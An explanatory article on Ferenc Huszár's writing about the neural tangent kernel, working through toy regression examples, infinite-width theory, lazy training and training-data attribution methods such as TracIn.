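# Ferenc Huszár's explanatory writing on the neural tangent kernel

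## What was Huszár explaining, and why did it need explaining?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a tool for studying how neural networks learn. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's prediction at another. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and proved that it becomes much simpler when a network is extremely wide. Ferenc Huszár, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, later wrote an informal introduction to it, "Some Intuition on the Neural Tangent Kernel", on his blog, inFERENCe. He used plotted curves from a regression problem with one input and one output, which is enough to introduce the subject.

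### A line through the marathon times

In *Generalization and Neural Networks*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides, Lawrence fits curves to the winning times of the Olympic marathon since 1896. The input $x$ is the year and the output $y$ is the winner's pace in minutes per kilometre. Regression means finding a function that predicts $y$ from $x$, and the simplest candidate is a straight line, $f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x$. This is a parametrised function, which means it has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and each setting of them gives a different line. Lawrence then adds higher powers of $x$, up to $x^{26}$, which gives a polynomial with 27 parameters. These are enough for the curve to pass exactly through the results of all 27 Games held between 1896 and 2012, including the very slow winning time from the badly organised 1904 race.

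To choose between settings one needs a score. A loss is a number that expresses how wrong a prediction is, and the usual choice in regression is the squared error, $(f(x) - y)^2$. Suppose, in round numbers, that $x$ counts decades from 1900, and that the current line gives 4 minutes per kilometre for 1920 against a true figure of 3.5. The loss at that point is 0.25. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter: here $2(f(x)-y) = 1$ for $w_0$ and $2(f(x)-y)x = 2$ for $w_1$. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way against its slope,

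$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \ell,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. With $\eta = 0.05$, the step lowers $w_0$ by 0.05 and $w_1$ by 0.1, and the prediction for 1920 falls from 4 to 3.75. Half of the error is gone.

The step has also moved the rest of the line. The prediction for 1960 has dropped by 0.65 and the one for 1900 by only 0.05, although the step used no data from either year. The NTK describes how a correction at one input changes the predictions at all the others.

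Training consists of many such steps. Ordinary gradient descent computes each step from the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for neural networks, estimates it from a small random batch of examples, sometimes just one, which takes less computation but is noisier.

A neural network is a parametrised function too, with a more tangled template. Lawrence writes a small one as

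$$f(x) = w_4^\top \phi(W_3\, \phi(W_2\, \phi(W_1 x))).$$

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, which are the parameters, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to every entry of the result. The entries of an intermediate layer's output are its hidden units, and the number of them is the layer's width. Doubling a parameter $w_1$ in a polynomial doubles its term and leaves the others unchanged, but the effect of a weight in an early layer of a network depends on all the weights in later layers and on whether the nonlinearities are flat or steep at their current inputs.

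### Kernels and random curves

There is an older way to fit the marathon data that does without slopes and intercepts. A kernel is a function $k(x, x')$ that measures the similarity of two inputs. One common choice is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2l^2}\right),$$

which is close to 1 for neighbouring Games and close to 0 for Games a century apart, if the length $l$ is a decade or two. A kernel method predicts the pace in a new year by combining the known results, and the kernel determines how much each of them counts. All the modeller's assumptions about what sort of curve to expect sit in the choice of $k$. A short $l$ allows rapid wiggles, while a long one forces the curve to change slowly.

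A Gaussian process uses a kernel to define a probability distribution over whole curves. A random curve's values at any finite set of years are jointly Gaussian, and the kernel gives the covariance between each pair. Years with high similarity under the kernel therefore tend to have similar values. Before conditioning on any data, samples from the process are random curves of a certain smoothness. Conditioning on the marathon results leaves the curves that agree with them, which are close together near the observations and spread out in the gaps.

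Researchers knew of a link between neural networks and Gaussian processes well before 2018. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a network with one hidden layer and random weights computes a random function which approaches a Gaussian process as the layer gets wider. The output is a sum of many small independent contributions, one from each hidden unit, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. Grosse (2021), in lecture slides from Toronto, compares this to the ideal gas law, where the behaviour of individual molecules is hopelessly complicated but their statistics are simple. Neal's result applies to networks with random weights or networks treated by Bayesian averaging, and does not cover what gradient descent does to a network during training.

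### Why good predictions were a puzzle

Statistics courses use the 26th-degree polynomial as the standard warning against overfitting. Lawrence splits a model's expected error into squared bias, variance and irreducible noise. Bias is error from a model being too simple for the data, while variance is error from a model being so flexible that slight changes in the training set greatly change the whole curve. A modern neural network is overparametrised, meaning that it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data, often far more. The argument against the polynomial implies that such a network should predict badly on new data.

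Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty in a 2016 paper on rethinking generalisation. They trained standard image classifiers on a standard dataset after replacing the correct labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". The networks still learned to fit the training labels perfectly, but they could do no better than chance on new images because the random labels had no pattern to learn. Yet the same networks, trained in the same way on the true labels, classified most new images correctly.

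This is awkward for any theory that bounds the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) by the size of the model class, the set of functions a network can represent. Rademacher complexity, a common measure of that size, shows why. For labels of $+1$ and $-1$ it asks how well the best function in the class can match a random labelling of the $n$ training inputs, on average over labellings:

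$$R_n = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is a coin flip and $f$ takes the values $\pm 1$. The theory then guarantees, roughly, that the gap in error rate is no larger than $R_n$. But if the class contains a perfect match for every labelling, $R_n$ equals 1, and an error rate can never exceed 1 anyway. The guarantee is true and empty.

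The experiment rules out explanations of generalisation that look only at which functions a network can represent, because that set is the same for true labels and random ones. It doesn't by itself show that the theory of generalisation is wrong. Lawrence infers that generalisation must come "somehow from the algorithm", since the explicit penalties in the loss are too weak to account for it. That seems right but incomplete, because the algorithm is also the same in both runs. The explanation has to be that the training procedure favours some functions over others that fit the data equally well, in a way that helps on real images but not on noise. Nobody had a settled account of this preference when Huszár took up the topic. Schoenholz and Novak (2020), in *Fast and Easy Infinitely Wide Networks with Neural Tangents*, still listed why overparametrised networks generalise so well as an open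 problem in the field.

The second puzzle was about optimisation. With small enough steps, gradient descent is certain to work on a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl. But the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. For example, let $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, with one training example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The squared error is a parabola with a single minimum when viewed as a function of the prediction $f(1)$. As a function of $w_1$ and $w_2$, it is $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$, which has two separate curves of minima and a saddle point at the origin, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is still 1. A real network's loss has many such features, yet in practice they don't stop gradient descent from working.

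### Following the function

The toy case also illustrates the idea that Jacot and colleagues pursued. Its loss is non-convex in the parameters but convex in the predictions, and the loss remains convex in the predictions for a network of any size with a convex loss function such as squared error. They therefore proposed to follow how the network's function changes during training, instead of its parameters. But gradient descent does not change the predictions in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. It adjusts weights, and each adjustment shifts many predictions at once, as the marathon line shifted in 1900 and 1960 when only 1920 needed correcting. The NTK describes how these shifts are linked, and one can use it to write down how the function changes.

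The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is of limited use for most networks, because it depends on the current weights and so changes with every training step. The central result of Jacot and colleagues is that, as the hidden layers of a randomly initialised network become infinitely wide, the NTK converges to a fixed function of its two inputs and stays constant throughout training. Gradient descent on the network then becomes a kernel method, and under squared loss the prediction function follows a linear differential equation with an exact solution.

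They draw the connection with the random labels themselves, pointing out that kernel methods can also fit random labels and still predict well on real data. If a very wide network is effectively a kernel method, its good behaviour is no stranger than that of a much older and better understood technique. One still has to explain why the particular kernel suits real data, but there are tools for working on that question, provided that real networks are enough like infinitely wide ones.

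Arora, Du and colleagues credited the 2018 paper with introducing the kernel, but added that the kernel was already implicit in some other recent work. Lee and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result by studying the parameters. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, they showed that an infinitely wide network trains like its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights, which is linear in its parameters, as the marathon polynomial is.

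None of this is easy to get from the 2018 paper on a first reading. Before defining the NTK, Jacot and colleagues set up a space of functions with a seminorm that depends on the data, the dual of that space, matrix-valued kernels, and a map from the dual back to the functions. They then write the kernel as a sum of tensor products of derivatives. This setup is useful in the proofs, but the underlying question is how a training step at one point changes the prediction at another. That question takes only a derivative to answer and makes sense for a network of any width.

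### Huszár and his two texts

Huszár was trained in kernel methods. According to his profile at the University of Cambridge, he finished his doctorate there in 2013 on Bayesian inference, nonparametric methods and kernel methods. One of his supervisors was Carl Rasmussen, co-author of the standard textbook on Gaussian processes. He then worked at London technology companies, including Magic Pony Technology, a deep learning startup that Twitter bought in 2016, and joined Cambridge's computer science department in 2020. His list of research interests begins with why deep networks generalise and what roles SGD and overparametrisation play. Someone with that training and those interests would naturally want to understand a theorem that turns a trained network into a kernel method.

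On his blog's about page, *Ferenc Huszár*, Huszár recalls returning to machine learning research in 2015 after three years as a data scientist, having "basically slept through the deep learning revolution". He wrote the early posts to teach himself what he had missed. Later he turned to current papers, reinterpreting them and looking for links to things he already knew. He describes himself as more interested in understanding than in inventing new techniques, which helps explain why the NTK post examines a known object through small examples and offers no new theorem.

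The post seems to date from November 2020. A Chinese adaptation, *直观理解Neural Tangent Kernel*, shows that the post uses just one training example, a few functions simple enough to plot, and one gradient step for each. The only mathematics is a derivative and a first-order Taylor approximation, and the text comes with a code notebook. The intended reader is presumably someone who already trains models by gradient descent and has come across the term "neural tangent kernel", but has not managed to understand the theory.

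Huszár also wrote a shorter, rougher document about the kernel, which is easy to confuse with the post. *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs* is an undated note on HackMD, a site for shared documents, and is tagged "idea". It briefly explains the NTK, and then Huszár proposes a way to use the kernel to find out why a trained network misclassified an image. He suggests going back through copies of the network saved at different stages of training and checking, for every training example, whether a step on that example would have pushed the prediction for the image towards the right class or away from it. The examples with the worst influence might explain the mistake, for instance if they are similar images with different labels. The note reports no experiment.

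## How does Huszár explain the kernel?

In *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs*, Huszár derives the kernel with a short calculation. He takes a very small gradient step on a training example $(x, y)$ and looks at how the output changes at an input $x'$.

### One gradient step

Let the network have a single numerical output, $f(x, \theta)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, $\ell'$, times the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters. The step therefore moves the parameters by

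$$\theta' - \theta = -\eta\, \ell'(f(x,\theta), y)\, \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta).$$

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new output at $x'$:

$$f(x', \theta') \approx f(x', \theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x', \theta) \cdot (\theta' - \theta).$$

Putting the first line into the second yields

$$f(x', \theta') - f(x', \theta) \approx -\eta\, k(x, x')\, \ell'(f(x,\theta), y), \qquad k(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x', \theta).$$

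The inner product $k(x, x')$ is the neural tangent kernel, usually called the empirical NTK when it is computed for a finite network at its current parameters. The kernel is large and positive when the parameter changes that raise the output at $x$ also raise it at $x'$. The label $y$ enters only through $\ell'$, so the kernel doesn't depend on whether the prediction was right.

Huszár's note omits the minus sign from the formula for the change in output. The marathon line from the previous section shows why the sign is needed. For $f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x$ the gradient is $(1, x)$, so the kernel is $1 + xx'$. The step was taken at $x = 2$ (the 1920 Games), where the prediction was too high and $\ell'$ was 1. The kernel equals 5 at 1920, 13 at 1960 and 1 at 1900. Multiplying these values by $-0.05$ gives the falls of 0.25, 0.65 and 0.05 found in that section. Without the minus sign, the step would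 have raised a prediction that was already too high.

The omission is probably a slip. According to the Chinese adaptation, Huszár derives the kernel in the post without using a loss. He takes the step $\theta + \eta \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta)$, which directly increases the output at $x$ and changes the output at $x'$ by $+\eta\, k(x, x')$.

### One line, two kernels

The post's first example is a function with a separate parameter for every whole number, $f(i) = \theta_i$, which amounts to a look-up table. Its initial entries are $\theta_i = 3i + 2$, and the one observation is $(10, 50)$. A training step on the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, raises the entry at 10 from 32 to 35.6 and leaves the others unchanged. The kernel is 1 when $x = x'$ and 0 otherwise. Such a model can fit any training set, including one with random labels, but training never changes its output for inputs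 outside that set.

The second example is a line, $f(x) = \theta_1 x + \theta_2$, with $\theta = (3, 1)$ and the same observation. Its prediction at 10 is 31, which is 19 too low, so $\ell' = -38$. Huszár then writes the same line differently, as $\theta_1 x + 10\theta_2$ with $\theta = (3, 0.1)$. The two functions agree at every input, but the second has the gradient $(x, 10)$ instead of $(x, 1)$, and its kernel is $xx' + 100$ instead of $xx' + 1$. A single step of size 0.001 has these effects:

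| Input $x'$ | Change with $\theta_1 x + \theta_2$ | Change with $\theta_1 x + 10\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3.838 | +7.6 |
| 0 | +0.038 | +3.8 |
| −10 | −3.762 | 0 |

The factor of 10 counts twice. It makes the loss ten times more sensitive to $\theta_2$, so gradient descent moves $\theta_2$ ten times as far, and each unit of that movement then shifts the line ten times as much. In the first version the line mostly tilts, pivoting close to $x' = 0$. In the second it pivots at $-10$, and the prediction at 0 goes up by half as much as the one at 10. (The step of 0.1 that was harmless in the look-up table would throw the first line's prediction at 10 from 31 to about 415, because the kernel there is 101 and not 1.)

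The difference remains after more training. Repeating the step until the line passes through $(10, 50)$ gives a prediction at $x' = 0$ of about 1.19 in the first version and 10.5 in the second. Both versions fit the data perfectly, and both can represent the same set of lines, so the parametrisation alone can determine which of the perfectly fitting functions gradient descent finds. This is a small example of the kind of preference that the random-label experiments showed a theory of generalisation would need to explain.

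### A kernel that changes during training

The kernel of a line or a look-up table never changes, because their gradients don't involve the parameters. The post's last example is different. It is a tiny radial basis function network, a sum of bell-shaped bumps with adjustable heights and centres:

$$f(x) = \theta_1 e^{-(x-\theta_2)^2/30} + \theta_3 e^{-(x-\theta_4)^2/30} + \theta_5.$$

The starting values in the Chinese adaptation give a bump of height 4 centred at $-10$ and one of height 25 centred at 10, both added to a constant 50. For a step at $x = 10$, the kernel is then almost exactly $1 + e^{-(x'-10)^2/30}$. It is largest at $x' = 10$, where it equals 2, and falls to about 1 far away, where only the constant $\theta_5$ still has an effect. The step doesn't move the taller bump's centre, because the observation is at the very top of that bump, where the curve is flat and a sideways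 shift has no first-order effect on the output. The adaptation puts the largest change at $x' = 7$, which cannot be right for these values. Perhaps the plotted curve came from other values.

An off-centre peak is quite possible in general, and a single bump is enough to produce one. Take $f(x) = a\,e^{-(x-c)^2/2}$ with $c = 0$, and an observation at $x = 1$. There are two ways to raise the output at 1: make the bump taller, or slide it to the right. The kernel adds up both:

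$$k(1, x') = e^{-1/2}\, e^{-x'^2/2}\,(1 + a^2 x').$$

In the bracket, the 1 comes from the height and $a^2 x'$ from the sliding. When $a = 1$, the kernel peaks at $x' \approx 0.62$. When $a = 3$, sliding matters more and the peak is at about 0.95. The kernel is negative to the left of $-1/a^2$ because sliding the bump to the right lowers its left flank, so a step that raises the prediction at 1 lowers the predictions at those inputs. At $a = 1$, the kernel between the inputs 1 and $-1$ is zero even though the function has the same value at both, because the NTK measures how similarly the outputs respond to changes in the parameters, and equal outputs can respond differently.

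Training changes the kernel because it adjusts $a$ and $c$. Let $a = 1$, let the target at $x = 1$ be 3, and take one step of size 0.1 on the squared error. The height becomes 1.29 and the centre moves to 0.29. The first-order formula predicts a rise of 0.352 at $x = 1$, while the true rise is 0.397. With a step a tenth as large, the predicted rise is 0.0352 and the true rise is 0.0357, so the approximation improves quickly as the step shrinks. But the larger step changes $k(1, 1)$ from 0.74 to 1.11, so the next step would act on a noticeably different kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved that this drift disappears at infinite width. In the note, Huszár doubts that it disappears in real networks, and the proposal that follows doesn't require it to.

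### Tracing a mistake to its training data

To explain why a network misclassified an image $x'$, Huszár proposes applying the one-step formula at saved snapshots of the parameters, $\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots, \theta_K$. At each snapshot, a training example has a good influence if a small step on it would raise the probability of the correct class for $x'$. It has a bad influence if the step would lower that probability or raise the probability of the wrong class the network eventually chose.

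These definitions overlap. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog in a test image, a training step on another image could raise the probabilities of both "cat" and "dog" at the expense of "horse", and so count as both good and bad. One way to avoid this is to use the loss on the test image, which in ordinary classification depends only on the probability of the correct class.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, did this in a method called TracIn, which is otherwise very close to Huszár's idea. They begin with exact bookkeeping. If SGD uses one example per step, one can credit each change in the test image's loss to the example that SGD used at that step. Over a whole training run the credits add up to the total fall in the loss. Replaying every step is impractical, so they approximate each change to first order and use only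 the saved snapshots, or checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_i \eta_i\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_i, z) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_i, z'),$$

where $z$ is a training example, $z'$ the test example and $\eta_i$ the step size around checkpoint $i$. Training examples with positive scores are "proponents", which reduce the loss on $z'$, and those with negative scores are "opponents".

For a network with one output, each term is the NTK between the two inputs multiplied by the loss derivatives at both. Suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ and the kernel between two images is large and positive. If the labels match, the two derivatives normally have the same sign and the training image is a proponent; otherwise it is an opponent. Huszár was describing the second case when he suggested that a mistake might come from similar images with a different label. *Training Feature Attribution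 for Vision Models* (2025) explains negative scores the same way, but by "similar" it means images the model treats as similar, which may not look similar to a person.

The approximations are fairly accurate on a small scale. For a network with 240,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimate of each step's effect and the actual change in loss on 100 test images. Using only a few checkpoints is less accurate. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the final one did, because the gradients are tiny once the network has fitted its data. This supports Huszár's plan to look at all stages of training.

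Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They trained a classifier, changed the labels of 10% of the training images to the wrong class that the classifier scored highest, and trained again. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. They then ranked all the training images by self-influence, which is the TracIn score of an image on itself, expecting wrongly labelled images to come near the top. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the altered images. Two other methods found fewer than half by that point, and a random ordering would find a fifth.

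This is good evidence that TracIn helps clean up a dataset, but weak evidence for Huszár's use. Self-influence sets $z = z'$, so it is just a sum of squared gradient lengths and will be high for any image that was hard for the network to fit. Explaining a mistake depends on the kernel between two different images, which this experiment doesn't test.

Only examples are available for that. In one, a classifier mistook a test photograph of a microphone for a band-aid. The top proponents showed microphones of another style, and Pruthi and colleagues suggest that adding training images more like the test image might help. If so, the mistake came from a gap in the training set, which a ranking of the existing images can reveal only indirectly. Pruthi and colleagues also had to remove misclassified training images from the lists, because such images have large gradients and therefore get extreme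 scores for many unrelated test images. Removing them makes the lists easier to read, but it would also hide a wrongly labelled image that the network had failed to fit.

### Correcting for the parametrisation

Scores from raw gradient products also depend on how one parameterizes the model, as the two versions of the line show. This is correct for describing a single step of gradient descent, which depends on the parameterization too, but it is a weakness for measuring how the finished model depends on its data. Influence functions, one of the two rival methods in the CIFAR-10 experiment, avoid the problem by putting the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss) between the two gradients. Rescaling a parameter changes the gradients and the Hessian in ways that cancel, so both versions of the line get the same scores. But the Hessian of a large network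 is far too big to invert directly, and the derivation assumes that training has converged, which Pruthi and colleagues consider rarely true.

Most recent methods use some correction of this kind, but approximate it to reduce computation. *Traceprop* (2026) describes such preconditioning as turning a raw gradient product into strong attribution. It also reports that preconditioning usually requires one or two extra passes over the training set, which often take more compute than the fine-tuning run being explained. Traceprop avoids these passes by saving compressed gradients during training.

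Other methods use the NTK more explicitly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that TRAK replaces the trained network with its first-order Taylor expansion, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages the results over a few trained networks. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) build a Gaussian process from a network's tangent features and score a group of training examples by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without them. Their criterion is designed not to reward label noise, so it is presumably poor at finding the conflicting labels that Huszár was looking for.

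### Checking the scores by retraining

The direct way to test whether a training example caused a mistake is to remove it and train again. This takes many training runs, because the effect of one example is small and training is random. *LoRIF* (2026) includes such a test for 50 examples on GPT2-small, an early language model. It took 2,550 runs, with one run on the full data and 50 runs with one example removed for each of 50 random seeds.

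The more common test removes many examples at once. Researchers retrain the model on random halves of the training set, use the attribution scores to predict the output of each retrained model, and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) studied how reliable this test is in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. For CIFAR-10, they drew 300 random halves, trained 40 networks on each, and recorded how strongly every network favoured the correct class on 2,000 images. For the median image, the variance due to the random seed was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of half. By their formula, even perfect predictions of the average outcome would correlate at only about 0.48 with the results of single training runs.

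This is a problem for anyone trying to explain one network's mistake. If swapping half of the training data matters less than changing the seed, a single mislabelled photograph will rarely be why this network failed where another would have succeeded. A defender of TracIn could reply that it is meant to explain one particular run, including its seed, rather than predict the result of retraining. Pruthi and colleagues similarly argue that deletion is the wrong test when the data contain near copies, since removing one copy changes little even if the copies together had a large effect. That is a fair point about assigning credit, but someone who wants to repair the network by relabelling or deleting images needs to know what retraining would do.

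Variation between seeds does not always explain poor predictions. When Vary and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, the same noise ratio was only 0.39, and averaging over five seeds removed most of its effect. EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions, combined scores from ten trained models, but its predictions still reached a rank correlation of just 0.464. Huszár's version would use uncorrected gradients from one training run, so its rankings are better treated as a list of images worth inspecting than as a diagnosis.

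## What does the infinite-width theory say, and does it hold for real networks?

Huszár's look-up table and straight line are linear in their parameters, so their kernels stay the same throughout training. An infinitely wide network's kernel also stays the same, even though the network isn't linear in its parameters.

### A kernel made of averages

Take a network with $n$ hidden units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x),$$

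and draw every weight independently from a standard Gaussian. Its NTK is

$$k(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_i \phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x') \;+\; (x\cdot x')\,\frac1n\sum_i a_i^2\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x').$$

The first sum comes from the output weights $a_i$ and the second from the hidden weights $w_i$. Both are averages over independent units, so by the law of large numbers they converge to fixed values as $n$ grows. Two random initialisations give quite different kernels with ten units, but almost identical ones with a million. Without the factor $1/\sqrt n$, the kernel would grow in proportion to the width.

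Jacot and colleagues' first theorem extends this to any number of layers. With Gaussian initial weights and a factor of $1/\sqrt n$ in each layer, the initial kernel converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the scale of the initial parameters. Their second theorem is that the kernel stays at this limit throughout any fixed period of training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the whole training set with infinitesimally small steps.

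The proof requires a smooth nonlinearity and widens the layers one at a time. It doesn't cover the popular ReLU, $\phi(z) = \max(0,z)$, which has a corner, although Jacot and colleagues doubt that smoothness is strictly necessary. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora, Du and colleagues proved a version for ReLU networks of finite width. The width they require to guarantee an initial kernel within $\epsilon$ of its limit grows as $L^{14}/\epsilon^4$ for $L$ hidden layers. With two layers and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 160 million units per layer, ignoring constant factors. This width is sufficient but probably far more than necessary, so only experiments can show what happens at ordinary widths.

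### Lazy training

A network can learn while its kernel stays fixed, even though learning changes the weights and the kernel depends on them. A wider version of the toy network $w_1w_2x$ from the first section shows how. Let $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i a_i w_i x$. Suppose that the output at $x=1$ starts at 1, and that the squares of the $a_i$ and of the $w_i$ both average 1, so $k(1,1)=2$. A gradient step that should raise the output to 2, according to the first-order formula, changes each $a_i$ by $w_i/(2\sqrt n)$ and each $w_i$ by $a_i/(2\sqrt n)$.

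| Hidden units | Typical change in a weight | New output | New kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2.0025 | 2.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 2.000025 | 2.00025 |

In the wide network, thousands of tiny changes add up to the required change in output, but no weight moves far enough to alter the gradients much. This is lazy training. The network is then effectively linear in its parameters:

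$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

It usually remains a nonlinear function of its input $x$, as the marathon polynomial does.

### Learning with a fixed kernel

Suppose the loss is half the squared error, summed over the training set. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $y$ their targets, and $K$ the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. Under gradient flow the predictions change at the rate $-\eta K(f_t(X)-y)$. If $K$ is constant, this equation has the exact solution

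$$f_t(X) = y + e^{-\eta K t}\,(f_0(X)-y).$$

Each eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors across the training set, and the matrix exponential acts on each one separately. The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so the network learns the directions with large eigenvalues first.

For example, suppose two training points have kernel values of 1 on the diagonal of $K$ and 0.8 off it. The eigenvalues are 1.8, for errors that are equal at both points, and 0.2, for errors that are equal and opposite. Equal errors shrink quickly because correcting either point also helps the other, whereas opposite errors shrink slowly because each correction partly undoes the other. If the predictions start 3 and 1 too high, the average error is 2 and each error differs from it by 1. At $\eta t=1$ the average error has fallen to 0.33, but each error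 still differs from it by 0.82. The first prediction is then 1.15 too high, while the second has overshot its target and is 0.49 too low.

For a batch of 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues calculated the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to an almost constant function, so a wide network corrects the general level of its predictions about 40 times faster than it learns any distinction between digits. They suggest that this difference in speed is a reason to stop training early, since directions with small eigenvalues are typically noisier. But stopping early helps only if the pattern to be learned lies mainly in the directions with large eigenvalues.

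The solution also settles the optimisation puzzle for these networks. If all the eigenvalues of $K$ are positive, the training error goes to zero even though the loss is non-convex. Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues are positive when the inputs are distinct points on the unit sphere and the network has at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial nonlinearity.

Huszár's *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs* contains a slip about this result. He defines a sensitivity function $g$, the kernel multiplied by the loss derivative $\ell'$, and writes that $g$ becomes constant at infinite width, when only the kernel does. For half the squared error, $\ell'$ is the prediction error $f-y$, which shrinks as the network fits its data. If $g$ were constant, a prediction would keep moving at the same speed after reaching its target. The post itself seems correct, because the kernel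 stays fixed in the Chinese adaptation.

### Two kernels that are easy to confuse

The Gaussian process in Neal's result describes wide networks before training. For the network above, its covariance is the limit of the first average alone. Call this kernel $\Sigma$, and call the full NTK $\Theta$. With ReLU units and inputs of length 1, both depend only on the angle between the inputs:

| Angle between inputs | $\Sigma$ | $\Theta$ |
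|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 90° | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Training involves both kernels. By the end of gradient flow, the prediction at a new input $x$ is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,(y-f_0(X)).$$

The starting function $f_0$ is a random draw with covariance $\Sigma$, but the correction uses $\Theta$. If one trains many such networks from different initial weights, their predictions again form a Gaussian process. This differs from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution one gets by conditioning the untrained networks on the data, because the posterior uses $\Sigma$ in the correction as well. For example, if the only observation is a value of 1 at one input, the trained networks predict 0.47 on average at an input 60° away, while the posterior mean there is 0.61.

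*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* states more generally that, apart from special cases, the trained ensemble is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. Training only the last layer does give the posterior, because the second average then drops out of the NTK.

The Chinese adaptation ends by combining Neal's result with the two limit theorems to treat the outcome of gradient descent as a random process. This is right, but the adaptation doesn't mention that the kernels differ, so a reader could easily mistake the random process for a Bayesian posterior.

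### Testing Huszár's caveat

After stating the theory in his note, Huszár adds that it "likely doesn't hold in practice for real neural networks". The early evidence was mixed. Jacot and colleagues plotted the kernel of a four-layer network before and after 200 training steps. It visibly grew at width 500 but barely changed at width 10,000. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* reported excellent agreement between real networks and their linear approximations, even for one practical type of image classifier, provided the learning rate was small. But Arora and colleagues found that linearising a network of practical size could lower its accuracy at telling aeroplanes from cars by five percentage points.

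The most thorough early comparison is *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), by Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues. They tested three types of network on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs from the TracIn experiment. One was fully connected, with three layers of 2,048 units. The other two were convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole image, and had eight layers of 512 channels. Before classifying, one of these flattened its final feature maps into a long vector, and the other averaged each map over the image, a step called pooling.

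For each type, Lee and colleagues first trained a plain network with squared error, a small learning rate and no regularisation, to stay close to the theory. They then added common training practices, including larger learning rates, early stopping and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Finally, they computed the predictions of the two infinite-width kernels. The test accuracies, in per cent, for networks with the standard parametrisation and without data augmentation were:

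| Network | Plain | Best tuned | NTK | Kernel $\Sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8 | 55.9 | 58.1 | 58.6 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56.7 | 69.0 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.3 | 84.2 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

These networks were simple even for 2020, so the comparisons matter more than the absolute scores. The kernels beat the fully connected network even after tuning. Most of that advantage came from the absence of random variation, because averaging the predictions of many plain networks with different initial weights raised their accuracy to 58.1%, the same as the NTK's. The pooled network beat both kernels without any tuning. Its advantage isn't due to random variation, since averaging made it better still. (Preprocessing the images raised the NTK's score to 83.2%, so the gap does depend on how well one uses the kernel.)

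The flattened network fell in between. The kernels beat its plain version by ten points but lost to its tuned version. Two of the practices that helped, weight decay and large learning rates, also break the correspondence between networks and kernels. At least in this case, the network did better by leaving the regime the theory describes.

The kernel $\Sigma$ also did slightly better than the NTK in all three rows. It corresponds to a wide network where only the last layer is trained. Training every layer therefore brought no benefit in the infinite-width limit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deep networks succeed by learning useful intermediate representations.

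### Why a fixed kernel excludes feature learning

In the linear approximation, the entries of $\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)$ are fixed features of the input, and training only adjusts their coefficients. The random initial weights determine these features before training begins. Feature learning means changing the features to suit the task, which would change the kernel.

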